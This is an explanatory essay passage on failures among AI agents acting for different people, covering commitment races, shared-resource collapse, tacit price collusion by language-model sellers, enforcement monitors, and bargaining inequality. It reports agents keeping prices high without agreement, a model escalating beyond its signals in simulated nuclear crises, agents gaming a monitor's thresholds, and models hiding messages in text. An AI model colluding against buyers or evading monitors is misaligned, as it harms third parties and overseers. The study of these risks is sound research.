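If Robert has an ordinary assistant, Rita gains by buying the committing one, since she gets 4 instead of 2.5. If he has a committing one, she still gains as long as *t* is below 1/2, because 3 − 2*t* is then more than 2. Robert is in the same position, so both buy one. When *t* is below 1/4, they do better than they would with ordinary assistants, because a quick decision usually saves the car. When *t* is between 1/4 and 1/2, both would be better off with ordinary assistants, but neither gains by switching back alone. Friends who would have split the day amicably, for 3 each, do worse with committing assistants whenever *t* is above zero.

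Faster assistants can make clashes more likely. If each one binds itself at a random moment within a one-second interval, and a message takes 0.05 seconds to arrive, they clash about 10% of the time. If competition shortens the interval to 0.2 seconds, they clash about 44% of the time, and each friend's average falls from 2.8 to 2.1.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, described this kind of race between "consequentialists", agents that choose their actions solely by their expected consequences. They want to commit as soon as possible, but committing too soon can be disastrous. They don't care whether someone's past malice has limited their present options. If Robert's assistant is a consequentialist, it accepts 2 without resentment, which makes it profitable to commit against it. An angry person might refuse 2 and lose the car. An assistant known to do the same would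 be a poor target, but its refusal to yield is also a commitment, and two assistants with that policy could clash.

The hire firm could prevent some clashes with a compulsory delay. It would treat every demand as provisional for a minute, show each assistant what the other had demanded, and then let them confirm or withdraw. This gives both a chance to avoid losing the car, but the assistants may then compete to be the first to show that they can't withdraw.

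It is unclear whether much more capable AI would avoid the problem. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and narrowed the claim to say that the proposed method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

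Language models already reason about commitment when playing strategic games. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, while GPT-5.2 never did. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. Because the games simulated nuclear crises, we can infer little from these percentages about how assistants would behave when arranging car hire. But they suggest that an assistant's reliability in small matters may be a poor guide to its behaviour when the stakes are higher.

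### Commitments that help both sides

Commitment can also prevent conflict, as Dafoe and colleagues point out for the game of chicken. When only Rita's assistant can commit, the friends' payoffs add up to 6, compared with an average total of 5 when neither assistant can. Robert is worse off, but the friends no longer risk losing the car.

A conditional commitment can make the result fairer. Suppose Rita's assistant commits to splitting the day if Robert's assistant agrees to split it, and to insisting otherwise. Robert's assistant can now get 3 for him by splitting or 1 by insisting, so it splits. If Robert's assistant makes the same commitment, Rita's has the same reason to split. Both assistants still threaten to insist, but neither has to carry out the threat.

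*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work on such commitment games, in which agents first choose commitments and then act. Conditional commitments can make mutual cooperation a stable equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But the agents have to reveal their commitment strategies, or even their models' source code, which may be impractical. Different agents may also implement commitments in incompatible ways. For example, Robert's assistant might be unable to read the condition and see only a demand for the whole day, which would put the friends back in the race.

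The effect of commitments therefore depends partly on which kinds institutions accept. A hire firm that accepts only unconditional demands rewards the fastest assistant, while one that also accepts conditional offers makes it easier to split the day. Hammond and colleagues also suggest identifying agents so that they can build reputations, which create trust without any binding device. An agent could still try to become known for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards.

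### Driving, fishing and donating

The clearest experimental case of miscoordination is a driving test that Hammond and colleagues ran with older models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and each model chose a simple action, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed. A run failed if their actions blocked the ambulance. The pair trained on different rules failed in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

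Neither car had anything to gain by choosing a particular side, so conflicting interests don't explain the difference. The experimenters deliberately gave the models incompatible rules, so the result shows how much damage such a clash can do, but not how often it will happen between assistants from different companies. Each car failed by following its own country's rules, so newer models might fail too if they had the same training and no chance to communicate.

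*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) used a simulation called GovSim to test how 15 language models manage shared resources in scenarios about a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Each simulation has five agents that run on the same model, and each agent's goal is to maximise its own consumption and survive (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of cases.

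A slightly larger catch can be enough to deplete a shared fishery. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tonnes. If five agents take 10 tonnes each, the stock returns to 100 tonnes every month. If they take 12 each, it drops to 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, which is less than the 60 tonnes they want to catch.

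By the strict definition, the collapse is a conflict, because all five agents could have caught more over time by catching less each month. But Piatti and colleagues found that communication, the standard remedy for miscoordination, was key to success. One explanation is that the agents meet repeatedly. They can agree on a quota, and an agent that exceeds it can expect the others to take more next month. In a single round, an agent would have much less reason to keep to the quota.

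Some of the failure may also be due to ignorance. The reproducibility study describes a prompt that tells each agent how much everyone can take before the resource starts to shrink. The prompt is there because agents may be unable to predict the long-term effects of their actions. If an agent stops overfishing once it has this information, its incentives weren't the whole problem. Other researchers have tried remedies closer to those the scheme lists for conflict. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which builds on GovSim, cites recent studies of elected leaders, sanctions and reputation.

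In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donor game, in which one player can give up resources so that another gains more than the first loses. The game ran for ten generations. After each one, the most successful half of the agents survived, and new agents devised their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Claude agents cooperated more than GPT-4 or Gemini agents even though the rules were the same for every model, so we can't tell from the payoffs alone whether a population of assistants will end up in conflict.

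*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses a weakness that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged in their study. A model may tend to make strategies more or less generous when it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive, and the original design can't distinguish this drift from the effect of selection. The 2026 study therefore adds a comparison without selection. It also doesn't tell its agents the market's rules, so the agents can't plan around them.

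Two other studies from 2026 suggest that better communication and stronger models won't be enough when interests diverge. In *Cooperate to Compete*, language models and people negotiate with rivals while trying to conquer territory on a map. Agents won 22.2% of games when they could negotiate freely, 16.7% when they could negotiate with only one partner, and 12.3% when the researchers restricted negotiation. Negotiating helped an agent win, but one player's win is a loss for the rest, so this doesn't show that negotiating made the group better off. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports that stronger models can make collective outcomes worse when resources are limited. This fits what Hammond and colleagues expect, which is that conflict, unlike miscoordination, may not decline as AI improves.

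### Markets with assistants on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft, simulates a market where assistants represent customers and other agents represent businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. One customer wants crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant can search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A fully met request is worth twice the average price of the items, so if the dish averages $10, a complete match for $9 gives her a gain of 20 − 9 = $11. A $9 meal without the music counts as a loss of $9, because a partial match has no value.

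When the search tool supplied the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

All the models also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, but the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may favour the first offer less.

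Suppose an assistant pays one restaurant $12 for the flautas, and a moment later an equally suitable restaurant offers them for $9. To avoid this, the assistant needs to wait and compare offers. Better communication wouldn't help, since the second restaurant did send its offer, and neither would a new incentive, since the assistant's instructions already tell it to find the lowest price. The case isn't a conflict under the definition, because moving the sale would cost the first restaurant its revenue. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes by the agents, not to misaligned incentives.

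The mistakes still affect incentives. A restaurant gains more by answering faster than by improving its food, and if all the restaurants pay for faster systems, they may end up with the same customers and higher costs. This resembles the race to commit, although no restaurant has made a threat. The three-part scheme has no failure label for this waste, since we want restaurants to compete.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of the company's employees for a week in December 2025. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents made 186 deals, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. This shows that assistants can complete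 trades for people with different interests. But we can't tell from the number of completed deals how many other trades both sides would have welcomed, or whether those trades didn't happen because of hard bargaining or because the agents never found each other.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) offers a way to separate these causes. It examines agents that bargain for firms in supply chains and compares their results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts optimally given what it can infer from the other's moves. The comparison shows whether an agent creates value, transfers it to the other side, or destroys it through delay or by accepting a deal worse than none.

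The same method works for the landlord who would accept £800 and the tenant whose limit is either £900 or £1,200. If both assistants knew both limits, they could always reach a deal, and the average combined gain would be £250. With private information, the landlord's best single offer reduces that average to £200. Suppose real assistants achieve £170. More skilful assistants could recover £30 of the £80 shortfall, but recovering the other £50 would require a way to verify the tenant's limit or a different way of bargaining.

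## When does cooperation between assistants count as collusion?

When a landlord's assistant bargains with a tenant's, an agreement usually counts as a success. But if two landlords' assistants agree not to let any flat for less than £1,000, their deal also suits both their users, at the tenants' expense. Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion, meaning unwanted cooperation between AI systems. An observer can't identify collusion from the users' payoffs alone, because someone first has to decide that the assistants ought to compete.

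A market with two sellers shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose two people each own a spring and sell mineral water, which costs them nothing to bottle. Each has an AI agent that decides how many crates to bring to market. If the agents bring *Q* crates in total, every crate sells for *P* = 100 − *Q*. When one agent brings *q* crates, the other earns most by bringing (100 − *q*)/2. Both agents do this when each brings 33.3 crates, so the price is 33.3 and each owner earns 1,111. The buyers gain too, since most of them would have paid more than 33.3. This gain, called consumer surplus, totals 2,222.

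If the agents bring only 25 crates each, the price rises to 50, each owner earns 1,250, and consumer surplus falls by 972 to 1,250. The owners together gain 278 of what the buyers lose, and the other 694 is the value of the crates that the agents no longer bring.

Each agent has served its owner well. If we considered only the owners' interests and wanted their agents to cooperate, we would reverse the labels and call competition a conflict, because it leaves both owners with less than they could have had, while 25 crates each puts them on the Pareto frontier.

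The high price is hard to sustain if the agents meet on only one market day. If one agent brings 25 crates, the other earns its owner the most, 1,406, by bringing 37.5. But if the first agent responds by competing on every later market day, the second gains 156 once and then loses 139 on each of those days. Cheating this way is profitable only if the second agent's owner values the next market day's earnings at less than about 53% of today's. Agents that meet often and can see each other's sales may therefore keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

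### Secrecy, broken rules and other people's losses

Suppose ten neighbours have assistants that pool their orders for heating oil. If they order separately, each pays £40 for delivery, which is what a trip costs the supplier. A single trip with ten stops costs the supplier £60, and it offers to make the trip for £10 per household. The neighbours save £300 in total, and the supplier makes a £40 profit. Most people would object to the spring owners' arrangement and approve of the neighbours'. Hammond and colleagues mention three typical features of collusion that might explain the difference: secrecy, a broken rule, and a loss to somebody else.

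Secrecy doesn't distinguish collusion from acceptable cooperation well. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes container shipping companies that signalled future price increases to each other through public announcements, until the European Commission made them stop. Neighbours buying together, meanwhile, might sensibly hide from their supplier how much they would be willing to pay. Secrecy matters more for detection, since language models can hide messages to each other in ordinary text.

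It is easier to establish that a rule was broken, but the law may not cover what software does. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that competition authorities have focused on explicit communication between competitors. A company that adopts pricing software without talking to its rivals would not violate most jurisdictions' competition statutes, even if the software learnt to keep prices high. By this test, the two spring owners would be colluding if their agents exchanged messages, but not if the agents reached the same price by watching each other.

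Whether cooperation causes a loss to somebody else is a better guide to collusion, but it covers too many cases. Suppose every buyer at the water market has an assistant, and the assistants jointly refuse to pay more than 10 a crate. The owners then do best by selling 90 crates at that price.

| What the agents do | Price | Each owner's profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' agents compete | 33.3 | 1,111 | 2,222 | 4,444 |
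| Owners' agents hold back crates | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| Buyers' assistants refuse to pay more than 10 | 10 | 450 | 4,050 | 4,950 |

Together, the owners lose 1,322 compared with competition, more than the buyers lose when the owners' agents hold back crates. Yet the total is the highest of the three, because more people get water that costs nothing to bottle. If the springs needed expensive upkeep, the owners might close them, and then everyone would lose. Assistants could make such a boycott easier to sustain. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites Thomas Schelling's insight that people can gain an advantage by having someone with different incentives bargain for them. A thirsty buyer might give in and pay 20, but an assistant built to refuse would not.

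Cooperation between assistants can be objectionable even when it doesn't reduce the total benefit. Suppose three assistants bid for a used guitar, which their users value at £300, £250 and £120. If the assistants bid against each other, the price rises to about £250. If the first two agree that only the first will bid, the same user gets the guitar for about £120. The total benefit is unchanged, but the seller receives £130 less and would have good reason to complain.

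The guitar's owner and the water buyers both rely on competition between other people's agents to get a fair price. The oil supplier doesn't rely on the neighbours competing, since it offered the discount and profits from it. A workable test for collusion is therefore whether the agents' cooperation harms someone whom competition between them would have protected.

This leaves less to judge, but people can still disagree about whether the spring owners are entitled to buyers who act separately. Idowu and colleagues say that the boundary between collusion and useful cooperation depends on context and is hard for current detection algorithms to identify. They also warn that heavy penalties for all coordination could discourage agents from cooperating where it helps. For example, a monitor that fined assistants whenever their orders arrived together would stop the neighbours' oil delivery.

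### Petrol prices in Germany

The German petrol market offers evidence from real sellers, although their software predates today's language models. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as more price changes per day and faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks, which happened at about 20% of stations.

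Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each station would adopt, on the assumption that headquarters helps with the cost. Clark and Ershov report that, by this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. These figures replace the estimates of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in markets with two stations from a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues still cite.

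If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that costs €1.40, a 40% higher margin raises the price by about 3 cents. Where margins rose matters more here than how much. According to the published article, margins didn't rise at stations without local competitors, and in markets with two or three stations they rose only if all of them adopted the software. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station with no competitor should have gained too.

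Clark and Ershov add that, where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Fast reactions make cheating unprofitable. In the water market, an agent that brings extra crates gains 156 if the other agent takes a full market day to react, but only about 16 if it reacts after a tenth of the day.

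The evidence is still indirect, because nobody observed the software's rules and the economists couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the petrol brands or software companies. But drivers rely on petrol stations to undercut each other, and they paid more where the stations' software had weakened that rivalry. By the test of reliance, this is probably collusion, even if it was lawful and nobody intended it.

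### Language models as sellers

In experiments, researchers can see what the pricing agents knew and what instructions they had. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents price similar products for two firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and their instructions asked for long-run profit without mentioning collusion. They were not told that the competitor was a computer.

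Prices still ended up above the competitive level, and small changes in the instructions affected them greatly. One version included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability. Another included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were higher with the first version, and total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned.

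The agents' notes suggest a reason, since 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Fish and colleagues did the original runs in the winter of 2023–24, but they report in an August 2026 version of the paper that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

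Collusion is relatively easy for two identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the differences between them. Two patient agents, instructed to maximise long-term profit, set prices about 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. That fits the water market, where the high price lasts only if both owners care about the future and can detect cheating.

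Adding sellers didn't always lower prices. With three patient agents, prices took longer to settle but still ended up 36% above the competitive level. That gap fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger model led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed about 21% above the competitive level, so unequal abilities may do little to protect buyers.

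Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way a firm connects a model to the market also affects prices. They used a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers and standard learning algorithms usually end up pricing near cost. Agents that read the full record of past prices and set a new price every period kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. But agents that received only a summary, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who read only the model's name and instructions could miss this difference.

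When the researchers mixed these kinds of agents, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it and took the customers. The first agent occasionally lowered its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Both could keep their prices above cost this way without settling on a shared price. Whether they were cooperating is unclear. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal connotations, whereas Fish and colleagues use it for any above-competitive prices that learning algorithms produce without human design. Under their definition, buyers' losses are enough to establish collusion, without proof of an agreement.

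### A market with public rules

*Institutional AI*, a January 2026 study of simulated markets, tests whether rules can prevent collusion. Two firms sell two goods, and each firm's agent decides how much of each good to produce. The agents can collude by dividing the market so that each firm dominates one good. The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with each other, and ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions.

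In one condition, the agents had no rules against collusion. In another, their instructions contained a written ban. In the third, a program monitored the market and enforced public rules with warnings, then fines, then suspension. The first fine took 35% of a firm's profit for the round, and higher levels took 75% and 100%. Firms could earn back good standing.

The researchers graded each simulation from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated the market for each good.

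| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, though the average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents. The enforced rules lowered the grade for every model and every pair, but the program intervened often. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 simulations.

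The researchers expect enforcement to deter collusion if the probability of detection times the penalty is at least the gain from colluding. In the water market, each owner gains 139 and a fine of 35% would cost 437.5, so a chance of a fine above 32% would deter an owner. A written ban with no penalty does not reduce the gain.

The grades are a weaker measure of harm to buyers because they measure specialisation and dominance, which the monitoring program also checks for. Firms that learnt to avoid triggering its thresholds would get better grades even if they found another way to keep prices high. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds may encourage this kind of gaming.

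Specialisation can also be harmless. The study builds on an experiment with older OpenAI models, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which one firm often ended up selling about 80 units of a good and the other about 5. The price of each good was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total number of units sold, and a unit cost 40 for the firm that specialised in it and 50 for the other. If the firms had competed in quantities, they would have sold 46.7 and 26.7 units at a price of 63.3, and each would have earned 1,444 from the two goods. With 80 and 5 units, the price is 57.5, and each firm earns about 1,438.

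On the 2026 scale, that division of the market would count as severe collusion, even though buyers pay less and neither firm gains. This calculation uses approximate figures from older models, so the newer agents may well have harmed buyers. The newer agents' profits fell under the enforced rules, but fines may account for part of the fall. A study that reported prices and consumer surplus alongside the grades would settle whether these agents harmed buyers.

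### Assistants that buy

All the pricing agents in these studies work for firms, and their collusion harms buyers. None of the experiments tests whether consumers' assistants collude with each other. The closest result comes from Fish and colleagues, who report similar findings when language models bid in auctions. Bidders profit by keeping bids low, so the seller would lose, as the guitar's owner did. But these were simple bidding agents in a laboratory and didn't represent consumers with different tastes.

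*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) finds that shopping agents running on different models favour different products from the same selection. Thousands of users with the same model might therefore buy the same kettle, but their assistants would be choosing independently rather than pooling their demand.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which a platform and sellers exploit AI shopping agents. The platform learns to place products in positions that an agent tends to favour, while sellers learn to write descriptions that sway it. Together, the two strategies cause consumers more than twice the harm they would if their effects were independent. Affonso calls this collusion but says that it requires no coordination. That is a broader use of the word than Hammond and colleagues make, since the platform and the sellers may be exploiting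 the same weakness without cooperating.

### Favouritism among users

The cooperation chapter of the 2024 ethics report treats favouritism among people with assistants as a form of inequality, because it starts from the question of who gains and who loses access, and people without assistants lose it. But the in-group it describes also differs from a cartel in how it arises.

A landlord's assistant saves time by giving the last viewing slot to an applicant whose assistant replied within seconds, whatever other landlords' assistants do. But bringing fewer crates earns a spring owner more only if the other owner's agent does the same. If one agent brings 25 crates while the other brings 33.3, its owner earns 1,042 instead of 1,111.

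Favouritism can turn into collusion if it starts to depend on favours in return. Suppose landlords' assistants keep their best slots for each other's users, even when an outsider would be a better tenant, because they expect the same treatment when their own users look for a flat. Each assistant gives up a benefit its user could have had, in the hope that the group will make up for it later. Outsiders who relied on each landlord to choose the best tenant lose their chance.

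An applicant without an assistant misses the viewing whether other applicants' assistants are just faster or are trading favours, and a list of harms by effect would record the same loss in both cases. Getting an assistant would solve the problem if speed is the only reason, but it might not help at all if the assistants are trading favours and the new one has none to offer.

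## Which harms does the three-part scheme miss?

An applicant without an assistant who loses a viewing because other people's assistants reply faster has suffered a loss, but it isn't miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Robert can be in much the same position even though he has an assistant. Suppose he and Rita dine together every Friday for 50 weeks, and her faster assistant books the sushi restaurant every time. With the original payoffs, she gets 100 over the year and he gets 50. If they took turns, each would get 75. Rita would lose 25 by switching, so the year of sushi is on the Pareto frontier, as a single sushi dinner was. It therefore doesn't count as a failure under the three-part scheme, though it would still count as coercion under the ethics report.

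Suppose Robert gets tired of sushi, and in ten of the 50 weeks he tells his assistant to book the pizzeria regardless. The friends miss each other on those evenings, so Rita gets 80 and Robert gets 40. This year does contain conflict, so anyone who judged assistants by how rarely they end up in conflict would prefer the year in which Robert always gave in. A developer who trained assistants on that measure could end up with ones that yield to whoever is pushiest.

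One could reply that the payoffs leave out the damage to their friendship. If a soured friendship lowers each of their payoffs by 30 over the year, the year of sushi is worth 70 to Rita and 20 to Robert. Both would do better by taking turns, so the case counts as a conflict after all. But if the soured friendship lowers Rita's payoff by less than 25, she still prefers sushi every week, and the case doesn't count as a conflict, however much Robert suffers.

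Hammond and colleagues list coercion under conflict, but their examples are threats. Rita's assistant makes an ordinary booking without threatening anything, and Robert goes along because he would rather eat sushi with a friend than pizza alone.

Hammond and colleagues also mention "bargaining solutions", which are principles for choosing one outcome when the parties want different ones. John Nash's solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. For the landlord who would accept £800 and the tenant who would pay £1,000, a rent of *r* gives a product of (*r* − 800)(1,000 − *r*). This is largest at £900, where each side gains £100 and the product is 10,000. At £999 it is 199. The product is therefore one way to tell a lopsided deal from an even one. But Hammond and colleagues bring in these principles to stop people from making incompatible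 demands, and two assistants that both settle for £999 avoid that problem just as well as two that settle for £900.

### What a weaker assistant costs its user

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over vehicles, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself.

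To measure what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Against a strong seller, weak buyers paid 1 to 2% more than a strong buyer did. Against a strong buyer, weak sellers received 7 to 14% less than a strong seller did, about 9.5% on average.

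These percentages make the losses look smaller than they are. A strong buyer facing a strong seller got 6.1% off the retail price, while GPT-3.5 got only 3.0% off, so its user lost about half the discount. The sellers' 9.5% loss is a share of the price, so it takes a larger share of the profit. Suppose a dealer bought a car for £16,000 and would have sold it for £20,000. If a weak agent sells it for 9.5% less, at £18,100, the profit falls from £4,000 to £2,100.

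All the pairings reached a deal in these 39 cases, so the losses come from how the two sides divided the gain, which the definition of conflict leaves out. Zhu and colleagues call their game zero-sum, but that is true only of the price, once a deal is certain. If two agents haggle until time runs out and miss a deal that both users wanted, both users lose, which counts as conflict. The same pair of agents can thus cause both kinds of harm, but the three-part scheme covers only the missed deal.

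The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers with small models on their phones who face merchants with large models in the cloud, but their results suggest that a small shop with a cheap agent could lose more.

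Some losses came from incompetence. The smallest Qwen model went over its user's budget 11.8% of the time, and the overspending was worse when the budget was low, so it would harm poorer users most. Hammond and colleagues allow for incompetence among their risk factors, but an assistant could overspend in the same way on an ordinary shopping website, with no other assistant involved.

Most of these models are well out of date, but *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) tests newer ones in basic bargaining games and reports that exploitative patterns persist even though these models are more capable.

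Anthropic tested the same question with real belongings in its staff marketplace. It ran one market whose trades employees carried out and three simulated copies with the same people and goods. In two of the four runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

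For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent, in a market where the average price was about $20. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Employees couldn't close the gap by telling their agents to bargain hard, because agents with those instructions did no better once Anthropic accounted for their users' higher asking prices.

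People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. If the market as a whole had lost those trades, the scheme would count the loss as conflict, but if the trades only moved from one colleague to another, it would give them no label. The agents made 782 deals across the four runs. The run that counted produced 186, so the other three averaged 199. Unless the second all-Opus run was far busier than the first, the mixed markets were at least as active as the all-Opus ones, so the deals that Haiku users missed probably went to colleagues with Opus.

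The participants barely noticed any of this. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants were volunteers from one company in a friendly market, and Opus agents may have done better partly by finding better opportunities rather than by bargaining better. Still, someone who overpays by $2.45 on each of 100 purchases a year loses $245, even if every deal feels fair. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that the law copes badly with disadvantages that build up in this way, because there may be no single clear wrong to complain about.

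Neither experiment had people bargain for themselves, so neither shows that a weak assistant is worse than none. A shy tenant might do better with a mediocre agent than in person. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) makes the broader point that agents could reduce other inequalities, above all the power of online platforms over their users. It also discusses two proposed remedies for unequal bargaining: a baseline service for everybody, and a system of credentials that lets an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. The credentials would keep a tenant's weak agent away from a landlord's strong one, but if most landlords have strong agents, the tenant would lose access to most of the flats.

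### People without an assistant

Suppose a clinic puts ten cancelled appointments online each week, and 20 patients want one. If they all check the website when they have time, each has an even chance of getting one. Then ten of them get assistants that check every minute, and those ten take every appointment. The assistants never clash, and each gets its user an appointment. The three-part scheme misses the other ten patients' loss because no assistant acts for them.

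Counting it wouldn't change the label. All ten appointments are in use, and giving one to a patient without an assistant would mean taking it from someone else, so the outcome is on the Pareto frontier for all 20 patients. Leaving out third parties and ignoring how people divide the gains are separate faults, and correcting only the first would still not identify anything wrong at the clinic.

Sharp and colleagues explain that people may lack an agent because none is available where they live, or because they can't afford one, use one or find one that supports their language. Access to a chatbot isn't enough, because a working agent also needs software that connects it to other systems. Some people don't want an agent. A patient who refuses to share medical details with an AI company now has a worse chance of getting an appointment. Such choices would put people at a greater disadvantage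 if public services started to assume that every citizen had an agent.

Hammond and colleagues mention the relationship between people with and without agents when they discuss agentic inequality, and suggest that governments could subsidise access. Sharp and colleagues go further with "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have access to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better agents or more of them.

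A public assistant would help a great deal with tasks where one person's success takes nothing from anyone else, such as filling in a form for a benefit that everyone eligible receives. It would help less with booking clinic appointments. If the public assistant checks the website every ten minutes and a paid one checks every minute, the patients who pay still get most of the appointments. If everyone's assistant is equally fast, patients have an even chance again, but now they all need an assistant to get an appointment.

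### Races for position

When people compete for a fixed number of appointments, one person's gain is another's loss. The three-part scheme has no failure for such constant-sum settings. It can still apply to most races between assistants for something scarce, because most races use up resources and the contestants would jointly gain by using less.

Suppose two people apply for the same flat, which is worth £100 to each of them. Their assistants can buy computing power to spot listings sooner and write better applications, and each applicant's chance of getting the flat equals their share of the total spending. If one spends £25, the other does best by spending £25 too. Each then has an even chance of getting the flat, which is worth £50, but a coin flip would have given them the same chance without the spending. Only one of them can have the flat, but both would prefer the coin flip, so the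 race is a conflict, like the one between fans who all buy ticket bots.

The definition works less well when one applicant is richer. Suppose a pound matters a third as much to the richer applicant as to the poorer one. In equilibrium, the richer applicant spends £56.25 and the poorer one £18.75, so the richer one gets the flat three times out of four. The table compares this race with two lotteries, after subtracting what the spending is worth to each applicant.

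| Way of choosing | Richer applicant's chance | Value to the richer | Value to the poorer | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending race | 75% | 56.25 | 6.25 | No |
| Lottery weighted three to one | 75% | 75 | 25 | Yes |
| Even lottery | 50% | 50 | 50 | Yes |

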